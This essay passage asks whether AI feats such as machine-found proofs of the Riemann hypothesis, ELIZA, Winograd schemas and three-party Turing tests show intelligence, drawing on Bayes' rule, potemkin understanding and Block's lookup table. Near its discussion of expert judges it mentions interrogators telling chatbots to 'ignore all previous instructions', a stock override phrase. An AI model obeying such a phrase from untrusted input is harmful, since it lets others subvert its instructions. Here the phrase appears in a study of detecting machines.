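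We learn much less about any one of these 10,000 agents from their proof than we learn about a mathematician who proves a theorem alone. If each agent had worked alone, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 per cent, but an agent picked at random would almost certainly have failed. Reliable proof checking makes this strategy practical, because it can pick out the one success and the failures cost only money. The real agents shared their results, so the calculation doesn't describe them, and perhaps none of them could have found the proof alone.

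The agents must have been very good at choosing which arguments to pursue, because they could not have succeeded through sheer quantity. If an argument has 100 steps and there are ten reasonable choices at each, there are 10^100 possible arguments. The agents produced only about 10^11 tokens in all, so they can have examined only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. They also had nothing like Deep Blue's hand-built evaluation function to guide their choices.

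Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes agents that were autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The ability to solve the problem belongs to the whole system, which includes the model, the way the agents shared their work, and the staff. The system's abilities can be studied like those of a research institute. An institute's publications are good evidence of what the institute can do, but they don't show whether a particular member could have written them, or what that member would do with a different kind of task.

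### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a precise limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a known estimate. His hypothesis, in its exact form, is that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on a single line, except for some that mathematicians already understood.

In August 2026 a member of staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent. In October an AI system proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, and human experts have since worked through the proof, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports.

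On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written. There is no accompanying paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, volunteers certified the proof by answering four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed a week earlier:

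1. *Is the formal statement the right one?* It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same result.
3. *Does it prove that statement and not a similar one?* Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched exactly.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's kernel and several separately written checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with their own proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

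Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 175,187 modules, or separate files, and that one of the independent checkers processed all of them in under 28 minutes.

None of these checks shows how much of the proof was Claude's work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He worked with Claude for months. By contrast, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which its models found from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises. Those results are better evidence of what a system can do without an expert's guidance, though a single prompt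 can still start a large number of agents.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

Mathematicians were arguing about the value of such proofs well before November. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presented a declaration by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major open problems in many fields. They objected to companies using these problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which is what mathematicians want.

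The medallists wrote that a solution to a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify the solution for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain why the sign was so reliable. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. Nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true, so the two usually came together. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede therefore call OpenAI's result an answer but not yet a solution.

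People can also gain understanding from a problem they fail to solve, and a test that counts only solved problems would give them no credit for it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), the medallist Timothy Gowers recalls that at about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but noticed a pattern in the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and these always differ by 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. Fourth powers lead in the same way to 24, which is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

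The declaration is about whether mathematicians gain understanding, not whether the machine has any. A system might understand well why a theorem is true and still produce millions of lines that no one can read. Examiners then lose a check they rely on with people, who can explain their proof at a blackboard and answer questions about it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results of 20 November by how well people had digested them. A readable proof about the Euler equations came first. Next was a proof that Navier–Stokes flows can break down with no outside force, which people can read but still needs proper writing up. The Riemann proof came last.

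Some mathematicians found the declaration unconvincing. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians have long accepted results that no one person can absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. He writes that if celebrated problems turn out to be fairly easy for machines, we will have learned something about problems we thought required exceptional ingenuity. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities and journals have rewarded mathematicians for output for decades.

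Nguyen meant his remark as encouragement, but it also weakens the case for using mathematics as a test of intelligence. If enough computing power can replace the ingenuity a person would need, a solution is no longer good evidence of ingenuity. Hofstadter came to a similar conclusion about chess.

### What a new answer rules out

A good reason to take these proofs more seriously than a chess victory or an examination result is that nobody had solved the problems before, so the systems can't have memorised the solutions. Quanta Magazine reports that in one case AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had claimed could not exist. A system that only repeated what it had read would have made the same mistake.

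According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance more often than any other problem as the sign of a dangerously advanced AI. He argues that this removes the suspicion that AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as adding that forecasters a week earlier had expected a proof in 2035. The argument is strong because a result is much harder to explain away when people chose the test beforehand and expected the machine to fail it.

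A system with no existing answer to copy can still rely on a great deal of earlier work. The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were close to similar results on fluids, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Human mathematicians also build on other people's ideas, so none of this makes the proofs less original than theirs.

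Reports of success also need a count of failures. The AlphaEvolve study includes one, reporting that the system fell short on eight of 67 problems. In September, OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. That is an astonishing result, but a mathematician can't work out from it how likely the same system would be to solve her own open problem.

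### Whether the other abilities came too

Someone who can prove a famous conjecture can normally also plan a project, notice which of their results matter, and tell good work from bad. The Navier–Stokes search is only limited evidence of whether the agents could do these things, because the staff did part of this work for them. According to OpenAI, the staff moved agents to the problem they judged most promising and used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group.

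People outside the companies can't easily try the same systems on other work. OpenAI found its Navier–Stokes proof with an internal model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Alpöge also used an internal model for the Riemann hypothesis, as Tao notes. If a publicly available model planned a research project badly, this would not show that the systems behind the proofs would too.

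Skill at proving theorems may also fail to carry over to work that is harder to check. An agent that stops at its first attempt does little harm in mathematics, because the proof checker Lean rejects an incorrect proof and another agent can try again. No program can reject a dull research question or a report that buries its main finding, so either the model has to judge its own output or a person does.

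## Conversation as a test of intelligence

Lean can check a proof, but a test of conversation needs a judge, so its result depends on what the judge expects of people and of machines. Researchers first saw how much these expectations matter with ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. People typed to it on an electric typewriter connected to a mainframe, and it typed back. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, though many now call it the first chatbot.

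### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA scanned the user's sentence for keywords. If it found several, it used the one with the highest rank. Each keyword had decomposition rules, which are patterns for dividing a sentence into parts, and the program tried them until one fitted. A reassembly rule then built the reply from some of those parts and a stock phrase.

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, works through the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The keyword is "you", and one of its decomposition rules is `(0 YOU 0 ME)`, where 0 stands for any number of words. This rule divides the sentence into four parts:

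| Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seems that | you | hate | me |

The reassembly rule is `(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)`. The program replaces the 3 with part 3 of the user's sentence and types "What makes you think I hate you". It only copies the word "hate". If the user had typed "It seems that you blorp me", the same rules would have produced "What makes you think I blorp you".

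When ELIZA found no keyword, it typed a remark that would suit almost anything or returned to something the user had mentioned earlier. Early in Weizenbaum's sample dialogue, the user says, "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later she types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The program produced this question, which looks like the most perceptive in the dialogue, only because it had no rule for "bullies".

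### What users read into the replies

Weizenbaum's best-known rules made ELIZA respond like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions. He chose this role because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. In the same way, users credited the program with knowledge, insight and reasoning, and Weizenbaum pointed out that they were supplying these qualities themselves.

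Weizenbaum began his paper on ELIZA by predicting that once someone explains such a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks, "I could have written that". But he later wrote that he was "startled to see how quickly and how very deeply" people became involved with the program, a remark that *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) traces to his 1976 book. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could type to it in private. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users still felt a sense of intimacy after they had learned how the program worked.

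A vice-president at the company where the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow worked once used the program thinking he was typing to Bobrow. He wanted to show the system to customers, and became annoyed when every remark came back as a question. Finally he typed his telephone number and asked for a call, but he left out the full stop that would have ended his message, so the program did not reply. According to Bobrow (Computer History Museum, 2024), the man then telephoned him, woke him up and asked why he was being so snotty. The vice-president had noticed that the replies were odd, but he put this down to rudeness because he was sure that he was dealing with a person.

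### Contests that rewarded evasion

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, gave programmers a reason to use ELIZA's methods. Each year's best chatbot won a bronze medal and several thousand dollars. Any program that fooled half the judges in the three-player game would have won a silver medal and $25,000, but none did (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025, *A Rigorous Turing Test*). Critics complained that untrained judges made hasty decisions and that the contest encouraged superficial tricks (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025, *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*). Joking or changing the subject was less likely to give a chatbot away than trying to answer a hard question.

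In 2014, the organisers of an event marking 60 years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed his test. It had fooled about 30 per cent of the judges, according to the website Commonsense Reasoning, and the organisers took Turing's forecast as the pass mark. Goostman's developers presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges could excuse its poor English and ignorance, much as ELIZA's users had excused a therapist who seemed to know nothing about boats.

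### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that a program couldn't pass by evasion. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, which he wrote with Davis and Morgenstern, proposes one as an alternative to Turing's test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words, which change what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, the first sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", and the program has to identify what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. People find both questions easy because they know how objects fit into containers.

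The test gives the program one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50 per cent on average. The designers also rejected pairs that a program could solve by word association. They would not use a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in print.

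At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. The first result clearly above chance, 57.1 per cent, came in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Scores then rose quickly, to 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). The November score came from RoBERTa, a language model that its developers had trained on a great deal of ordinary text and other researchers then trained on similar pronoun problems. One can put the trophy question to such a model by replacing "it" with a blank and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "the trophy" and "the suitcase" in that position.

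The test's designers had believed that a program that could reason with this kind of knowledge would know much more and could learn still more. RoBERTa could fill gaps in sentences but couldn't hold a conversation. Kocijan and his co-authors, who include two of those designers, conclude that solving the schemas is not the same as having common sense.

Hofstadter had been wrong about chess programs, but he was right about this test. In an email to Davis in February 2011, he predicted that engineers would find ultra-clever brute-force methods for the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. He expected tricks for one narrow problem, but the method that succeeded, training on large amounts of ordinary text, was general and also led to the models that can now hold a conversation.

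### The three-party experiments

The most thorough experiments with Turing's own test appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in the journal PNAS in May 2026. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator chat with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person, how confident they were and why.

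The first participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego, whose average age was 21. The next 158, whose average age was 39, came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. All three models received a basic prompt (a set of written instructions), which told them that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. It also included the rules of the game and some recent news. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played other games with a longer prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses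 slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

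Random guessing would have put every figure close to 50 per cent, so the low figures for ELIZA show that the interrogators weren't all guessing. Yet they chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real person almost three times out of four, significantly more often than chance in both groups. They chose LLaMa with the persona more often than chance on Prolific, but its figure among the undergraduates was not significantly different from chance.

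Whether the other machines passed depends on the rule. The organisers of Goostman's test assumed that fooling 30 per cent of interrogators was enough. By that rule, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed overall even without the persona, and ELIZA fell less than three percentage points short on Prolific. Jones and Bergen required a machine to do no worse than chance, and only the models with a persona did so in both groups.

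Critics could object that five minutes is too short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants from Prolific and games of exactly 15 minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. The 396 games had a median of 22 messages each. Interrogators picked GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59 per cent of the time, and LLaMa with the persona 56 per cent. ELIZA's share fell to 17 per cent.

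### What the judges went by

Turing imagined an interrogator who would ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, only 12 per cent of interrogations tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, and in 50 per cent they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. When explaining their verdicts, some wrote that they could "just tell", but the most common reasons were linguistic style (27 per cent), such as a typing error, and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions.

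The effect of the persona also suggests that success depends partly on style. GPT-4.5's success rate rose from 36 to 73 per cent with the longer prompt, which told the model what sort of person to sound like but didn't improve its mathematics or its understanding of the world. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves what that would take. That ability is arguably closer to what Turing wanted to test.

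GPT-4o and ELIZA got almost the same score, although GPT-4o can write computer programs and summarise legal documents, and ELIZA can only rearrange sentences. The test therefore can't be measuring general ability. Some interrogators took ELIZA for the human because it did not behave like the AI systems they knew. One found it sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. Bobrow's vice-president had made a similar mistake 60 years earlier, but he had never heard of a chatbot, while these interrogators were probably misled by their experience of polite ones.

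Interrogators were more often right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. A language model therefore has to hide much of its knowledge to do well, just as Turing expected his machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, or more exactly how well it fits the interrogator's idea of a person. This explains how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than people did. The model had instructions to play an introverted teenager who uses slang, while the human witnesses had none and might have done better with them. Because the test depends on the interrogator's expectations, the same model could also get a different score in a few years, once people have changed their minds about how machines talk.

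### Better judges and more time

An expert with plenty of time would set a harder test than a student chatting for five minutes. Very short chats favour the machine. In *Human or Not?*, an online game with two-minute conversations and more than 1.5 million players, people recognised a bot only 60 per cent of the time (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, 2026).

Rahimov and his colleagues tested whether better conditions help judges identify the machine. In their simple version, people chatted for two minutes with one partner, who was always a machine. In the other, they had five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, and both the judge and the human witness earned a bonus if the judge was right. Accuracy was higher in the second version, rising from 44 to 71 per cent when the machine had a persona and from 68 to 93 per cent when it did not. But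 the two versions differed in too many ways to tell which change helped. Each condition also had only about 30 to 40 judges, and the model, Llama 3.2 1B, was about 400 times smaller than the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen used.

Temtsin and her colleagues removed the time limit. At a university in New Zealand, only one of 37 interrogators misidentified GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The researchers also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and 21 of 37 interrogators were wrong. Turing's first rule compares how often interrogators are wrong in the two games, and GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by that measure.

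More time can't fully explain why these interrogators did so well. Their median game with the machine lasted 12 minutes, less than the 15 minutes in which Jones and Bergen's participants failed to spot GPT-5, and they were not significantly more accurate in longer games. A likelier explanation is that GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to answer in formal language. Rathi, Bergen and Jones found in a separate study, *Judging the Judges*, that formality is one of the signs by which judges recognise an AI.

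That study also raises doubts about how much judges gain from asking their own questions. Fifty students read transcripts of earlier conversations and decided whether each witness was human. They were right 60 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for the students who had held the conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The readers judged GPT-4o to be human 30 per cent of the time when it had a minimal prompt, but 84 per cent of the time when its prompt told it to write informally and make spelling mistakes.

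None of these studies used expert judges, and Temtsin's team deliberately excluded people with a background in computer science or philosophy from the game with the machine. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who said they knew a lot about language models were no better at spotting them, but saying this doesn't show that someone can recognise them. A proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would use as judges only the people who had proved best at telling machines from humans. Such people may exist, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, perhaps because the people who thought of doing this were better judges.

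Expert judges might well catch models that fool everybody else, but this would not necessarily make the game a better test of intelligence. An expert might identify a model because it obeys an odd command, which is a difference from people but not necessarily a lack of intelligence, or because it knows too much, which is a strength. To test understanding, the expert would have to ask questions that only someone who understands the subject can answer, and score the answers regardless of whether they sound human.

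### Fluent talk without a person behind it

Turing compared his game to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". This was a reasonable comparison in 1950, because the only things known to talk fluently and relevantly about whatever came up were people who understood what they were saying. A person can recite or bluff for a while, but can't memorise enough to be ready for every question. Philosophers later imagined a machine with a stored reply to everything, but no one could build it.

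ELIZA was an early exception, though only in a role where it could answer every remark with a question. Language models can talk about almost anything because they were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify them. People have often written about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, so a model can describe the wind convincingly without having felt it.

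The wind is an unusually clear case because everyone agrees that the model has not felt it. If a model explains why a bridge collapsed, it may have learned to really understand loads and materials, or only how engineers write about them. Anyone who read ELIZA's rules could see that the program knew nothing about boats or boyfriends. A language model's developers have no such rules to read, because they wrote none for its replies and its training produces only billions of numbers.

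## Why a pass means less when the machine is new

The more often something that does not understand bridges could explain a bridge collapse well, the less a good explanation proves about understanding. Examiners know from long experience that engineering students who don't understand bridges can rarely produce one. Nobody has that experience with a new kind of machine, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much this matters.

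### An invented example

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (her prior) that a candidate can reason about bridges. Candidates who have the ability pass her test 80 per cent of the time, since even good candidates have bad days. Those who lack it pass only 2 per cent of the time, by luck or by cramming. Out of 1,000 candidates, 200 have the ability and 160 of them pass, while 800 lack it and 16 of them pass. So 160 of the 176 people who pass, or 91 per cent, have the ability.

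Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line. If A stands for "the candidate has the ability" and the upright bar means "given", then:

`P(A | pass) = P(pass | A) × P(A) / [P(pass | A) × P(A) + P(pass | not A) × P(not A)]`

With these numbers, that is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.016), or 0.91.

Suppose a new kind of machine takes the test and passes. The examiner starts from the same 20 per cent and still assumes that a machine with the ability would pass with a probability of 0.8. But she doesn't know how often such a machine would pass without the ability. The probability might be 0.1, or it might be 0.8 if the machine has learned from thousands of engineers' reports what a good answer looks like.

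| Chance of a pass without the ability | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (people) | 40 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 67% |
| 0.45 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 20% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a pass is with the ability than without it. When it is 1, a pass tells the examiner nothing and she stays at 20 per cent. If she considers every value from 0.1 to 0.8 equally likely, she should use their average, 0.45, and ends at 31 per cent. (Averaging the final percentages instead would give 34, which is slightly too high, because a pass also makes the higher values in the range more likely.)

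The examiner's confidence fell from 91 to 31 per cent even though she did not assume that the machine was less likely than a person to have the ability. It fell because she knew that people pass without the ability only 2 per cent of the time, but had to allow for a wide range of rates for the machine. If she learned that the rate for machines of this kind was also 2 per cent, her confidence would return to 91 per cent.

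A low prior matters less in the long run if each pass is strong evidence. An examiner who starts at 2 per cent and can rely on the human figure reaches 45 per cent after one pass and 97 per cent after two independent ones, so a sceptic soon nearly agrees with a believer. With the machine, one pass moves the sceptic only from 2 to 3.5 per cent. This may be partly why people who started with different opinions of machines still disagree after so many passes.

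More tests of the same kind help surprisingly little. If the examiner spreads her uncertainty evenly over the range, a second pass raises her estimate that the machine has the ability from 31 to 40 per cent. Ten passes in a row raise it to 71 per cent, and she still learns less than she did from one pass by a person. These figures assume that a machine without the ability would need separate luck to pass each test. If a single trick gets it through every question, the later passes add even less.

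### Why people seldom pass without understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formally explains why the figure for people is small. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless conceivable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get haiku after haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can catch the mistake with one well-chosen poem.

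An interpretation of a concept can be written as a function f that labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on all of them is f*. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have understood the concept, so the examiner can skip the rest.

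Passing an exam written for people guarantees understanding only if the machine interprets the concept in one of the ways people do. Suppose an examiner shows a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables and asks whether it is a haiku. A system that counted letters instead of syllables might also correctly answer no, but be wrong about most other poems. Examiners have no question to catch this mistake because no pupil makes it. Mancoridis and her colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the Russian story, and conclude that exams written for people are valid for language models only if the models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

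They then looked for such cases in seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example, and just as often when asked to edit one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

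Some of these failures are less alien than the name suggests, since plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but not write one. The models are also old, and newer ones may do much better. But a correct definition was clearly weaker evidence about these models than it usually is about students, and the only way to find out how much weaker was to give the models the other tasks.

### Block's lookup table

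In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that always passes an hour-long typed conversation test but has no intelligence at all. Philosophers now call it Blockhead. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so a very large, well-funded team could in principle list them all and keep those in which one speaker always replies sensibly. The team might give the replies some character by choosing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

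The machine stores these conversations and does nothing but search them:

1. The interrogator types a sentence.
2. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The interrogator answers, and the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with exactly these three sentences.
4. It picks one of those at random, types the fourth sentence, and carries on in this way until the hour is over.

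Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and passes each one's moves on to the other. The man's brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant. Block accepted that a machine could be intelligent. If engineers built one that learned and solved problems by general principles, he wrote, its intelligence would belong to it and not to them, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents.

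In the invented example, Block's machine would be certain to pass without the ability to reason. If all machines without the ability were like that, a pass would lower the examiner's estimate of the chance that a machine can reason from 20 to 17 per cent, because a machine that really reasoned would fail one time in five and Block's machine never fails.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a table. Block estimated that there would be roughly 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Even conversations limited to 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, would have 10^400 possibilities, according to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026). The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how much information the laws of physics would allow a memorising machine to store and deliver, and concluded in *In Support of Behavioral Tests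 of Intelligence* (2015) that it could keep up a conversation for a few seconds at most.

Some critics draw a stronger conclusion from the size of the lookup table. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so a program small enough to exist must work without it. The critics say that to explain how such a program works, we would have to suppose that it contains concepts and can learn and reason. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who discusses this reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), finds it extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a side.

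Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, and a single imaginable exception refutes a definition. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants him this but thinks it makes no practical difference. He argues that no real machine could pass a proper test by memory alone, so a pass is practically proof that the machine is doing something more. Shieber adds that he has rebutted only Block's argument, and that another argument against the test may still succeed.

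Shieber is right that a tester with a real machine in front of her can ignore the complete table. But Block also argued that a machine could pass in a more practical way, by combining a modest store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, because it only has to do as well as people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. The calculations about the size of the universe don't apply to this mixture. They rule out one way of passing without the ability, but the probability of all the others remains unknown.

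Language models are not lookup tables of Block's sort either. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, which did well in the Turing tests described earlier, consists of about 405 billion numbers, far too few for a table with 10^400 entries. *Representation in large language models* (2025) finds the lookup-table view highly implausible in the cases it examines. But a system that does much more than look up answers may still fall far short of an engineer. It may have memorised some answers, reached others through patterns that hold for most examination questions, and worked out the rest. An examiner who sees only the answers can't tell how many were produced in each way.

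### Where an answer comes from

In February 2026 four researchers argued in *Nature* that current AI systems already have general intelligence, partly on the grounds that we judge other people by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that we never judge people by behaviour alone, because we also know that they are people. When somebody answers a hard question, it matters that a human brain produced the answer, and it matters even more that the person had no phone to look it up on.

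Maudlin compared this to shopping for fruit. In a grocer's shop, a quick glance is enough to tell that something grew on a tree. But if a shopper learns that many people have spent a lot of time making things that only look like fruit, and that some of them may be on the shelf, a glance should no longer satisfy her. The apples look the same and her eyesight is no worse, but she now has reason to doubt where they came from.

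This fits the invented example well. News of the imitations raises the probability that something other than fruit will look like fruit, just as the examiner had to raise her estimate of how likely a machine without the ability is to pass. It fits language models too, because their developers trained them to produce the text that a person would have written. Maudlin would give more credit to a silicon-based alien that behaved in the same way, since it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did instead of being built by engineers, so the machine's material isn't his reason for giving it less credit.

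A machine built to imitate reasoning might end up reasoning, perhaps because that is the best way to imitate it. An imitation apple, however good, can't become a real one, because real apples grow. A factory label is therefore enough to show that an apple is fake, but knowing that a machine was built to imitate reasoning only makes its answers weaker evidence that it reasons.

Maudlin goes further when he discusses Block's table. He writes that its size never mattered, and that language models have now proved that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he and the four researchers disagree about, but his point about evidence is sound without that assumption.

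### When equal scores mean different things

Psychologists met a similar problem long ago, when they gave tests to people unlike those for whom they had written them. They describe the answer to a single question with an equation:

`X = a + b·ξ + error`

X is the score on the question, and ξ (xi) is the construct, the ability or trait that the question should measure. The number a is the expected score when ξ is zero. The number b, which psychologists call the loading, is how much the score rises with each extra unit of ξ. The error covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck and tiredness. Psychologists learn almost nothing about ξ from a question with a loading near zero, even if the question looks sensible.

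Take another invented example, a reasoning question marked out of 100. For people, X = 50 + 10ξ, with ξ = 0 for the average person. Leaving errors aside, somebody who scores 70 is two units above average. Three machines with different equations could get the same score:

| Test taker | Equation | What a score of 70 means |
|---|---|---|
| Person | X = 50 + 10ξ | ξ = 2 |
| Machine 1 | X = 65 + 10ξ | ξ = 0.5 |
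| Machine 2 | X = 50 + 40ξ | ξ = 0.5 |
| Machine 3 | X = 70 + 0ξ | ξ could be anything |

Machine 1 has the same loading as people but starts 15 points higher, perhaps because the question suits it. If other machines have the same equation, a ten-point gap between two of them means as much as a ten-point gap between two people. But a tester can't compare a machine's score directly with a person's, because that requires both a and b to be the same. Machine 3 scores 70 whatever its ability, so a tester can't learn anything about its ability from the score.

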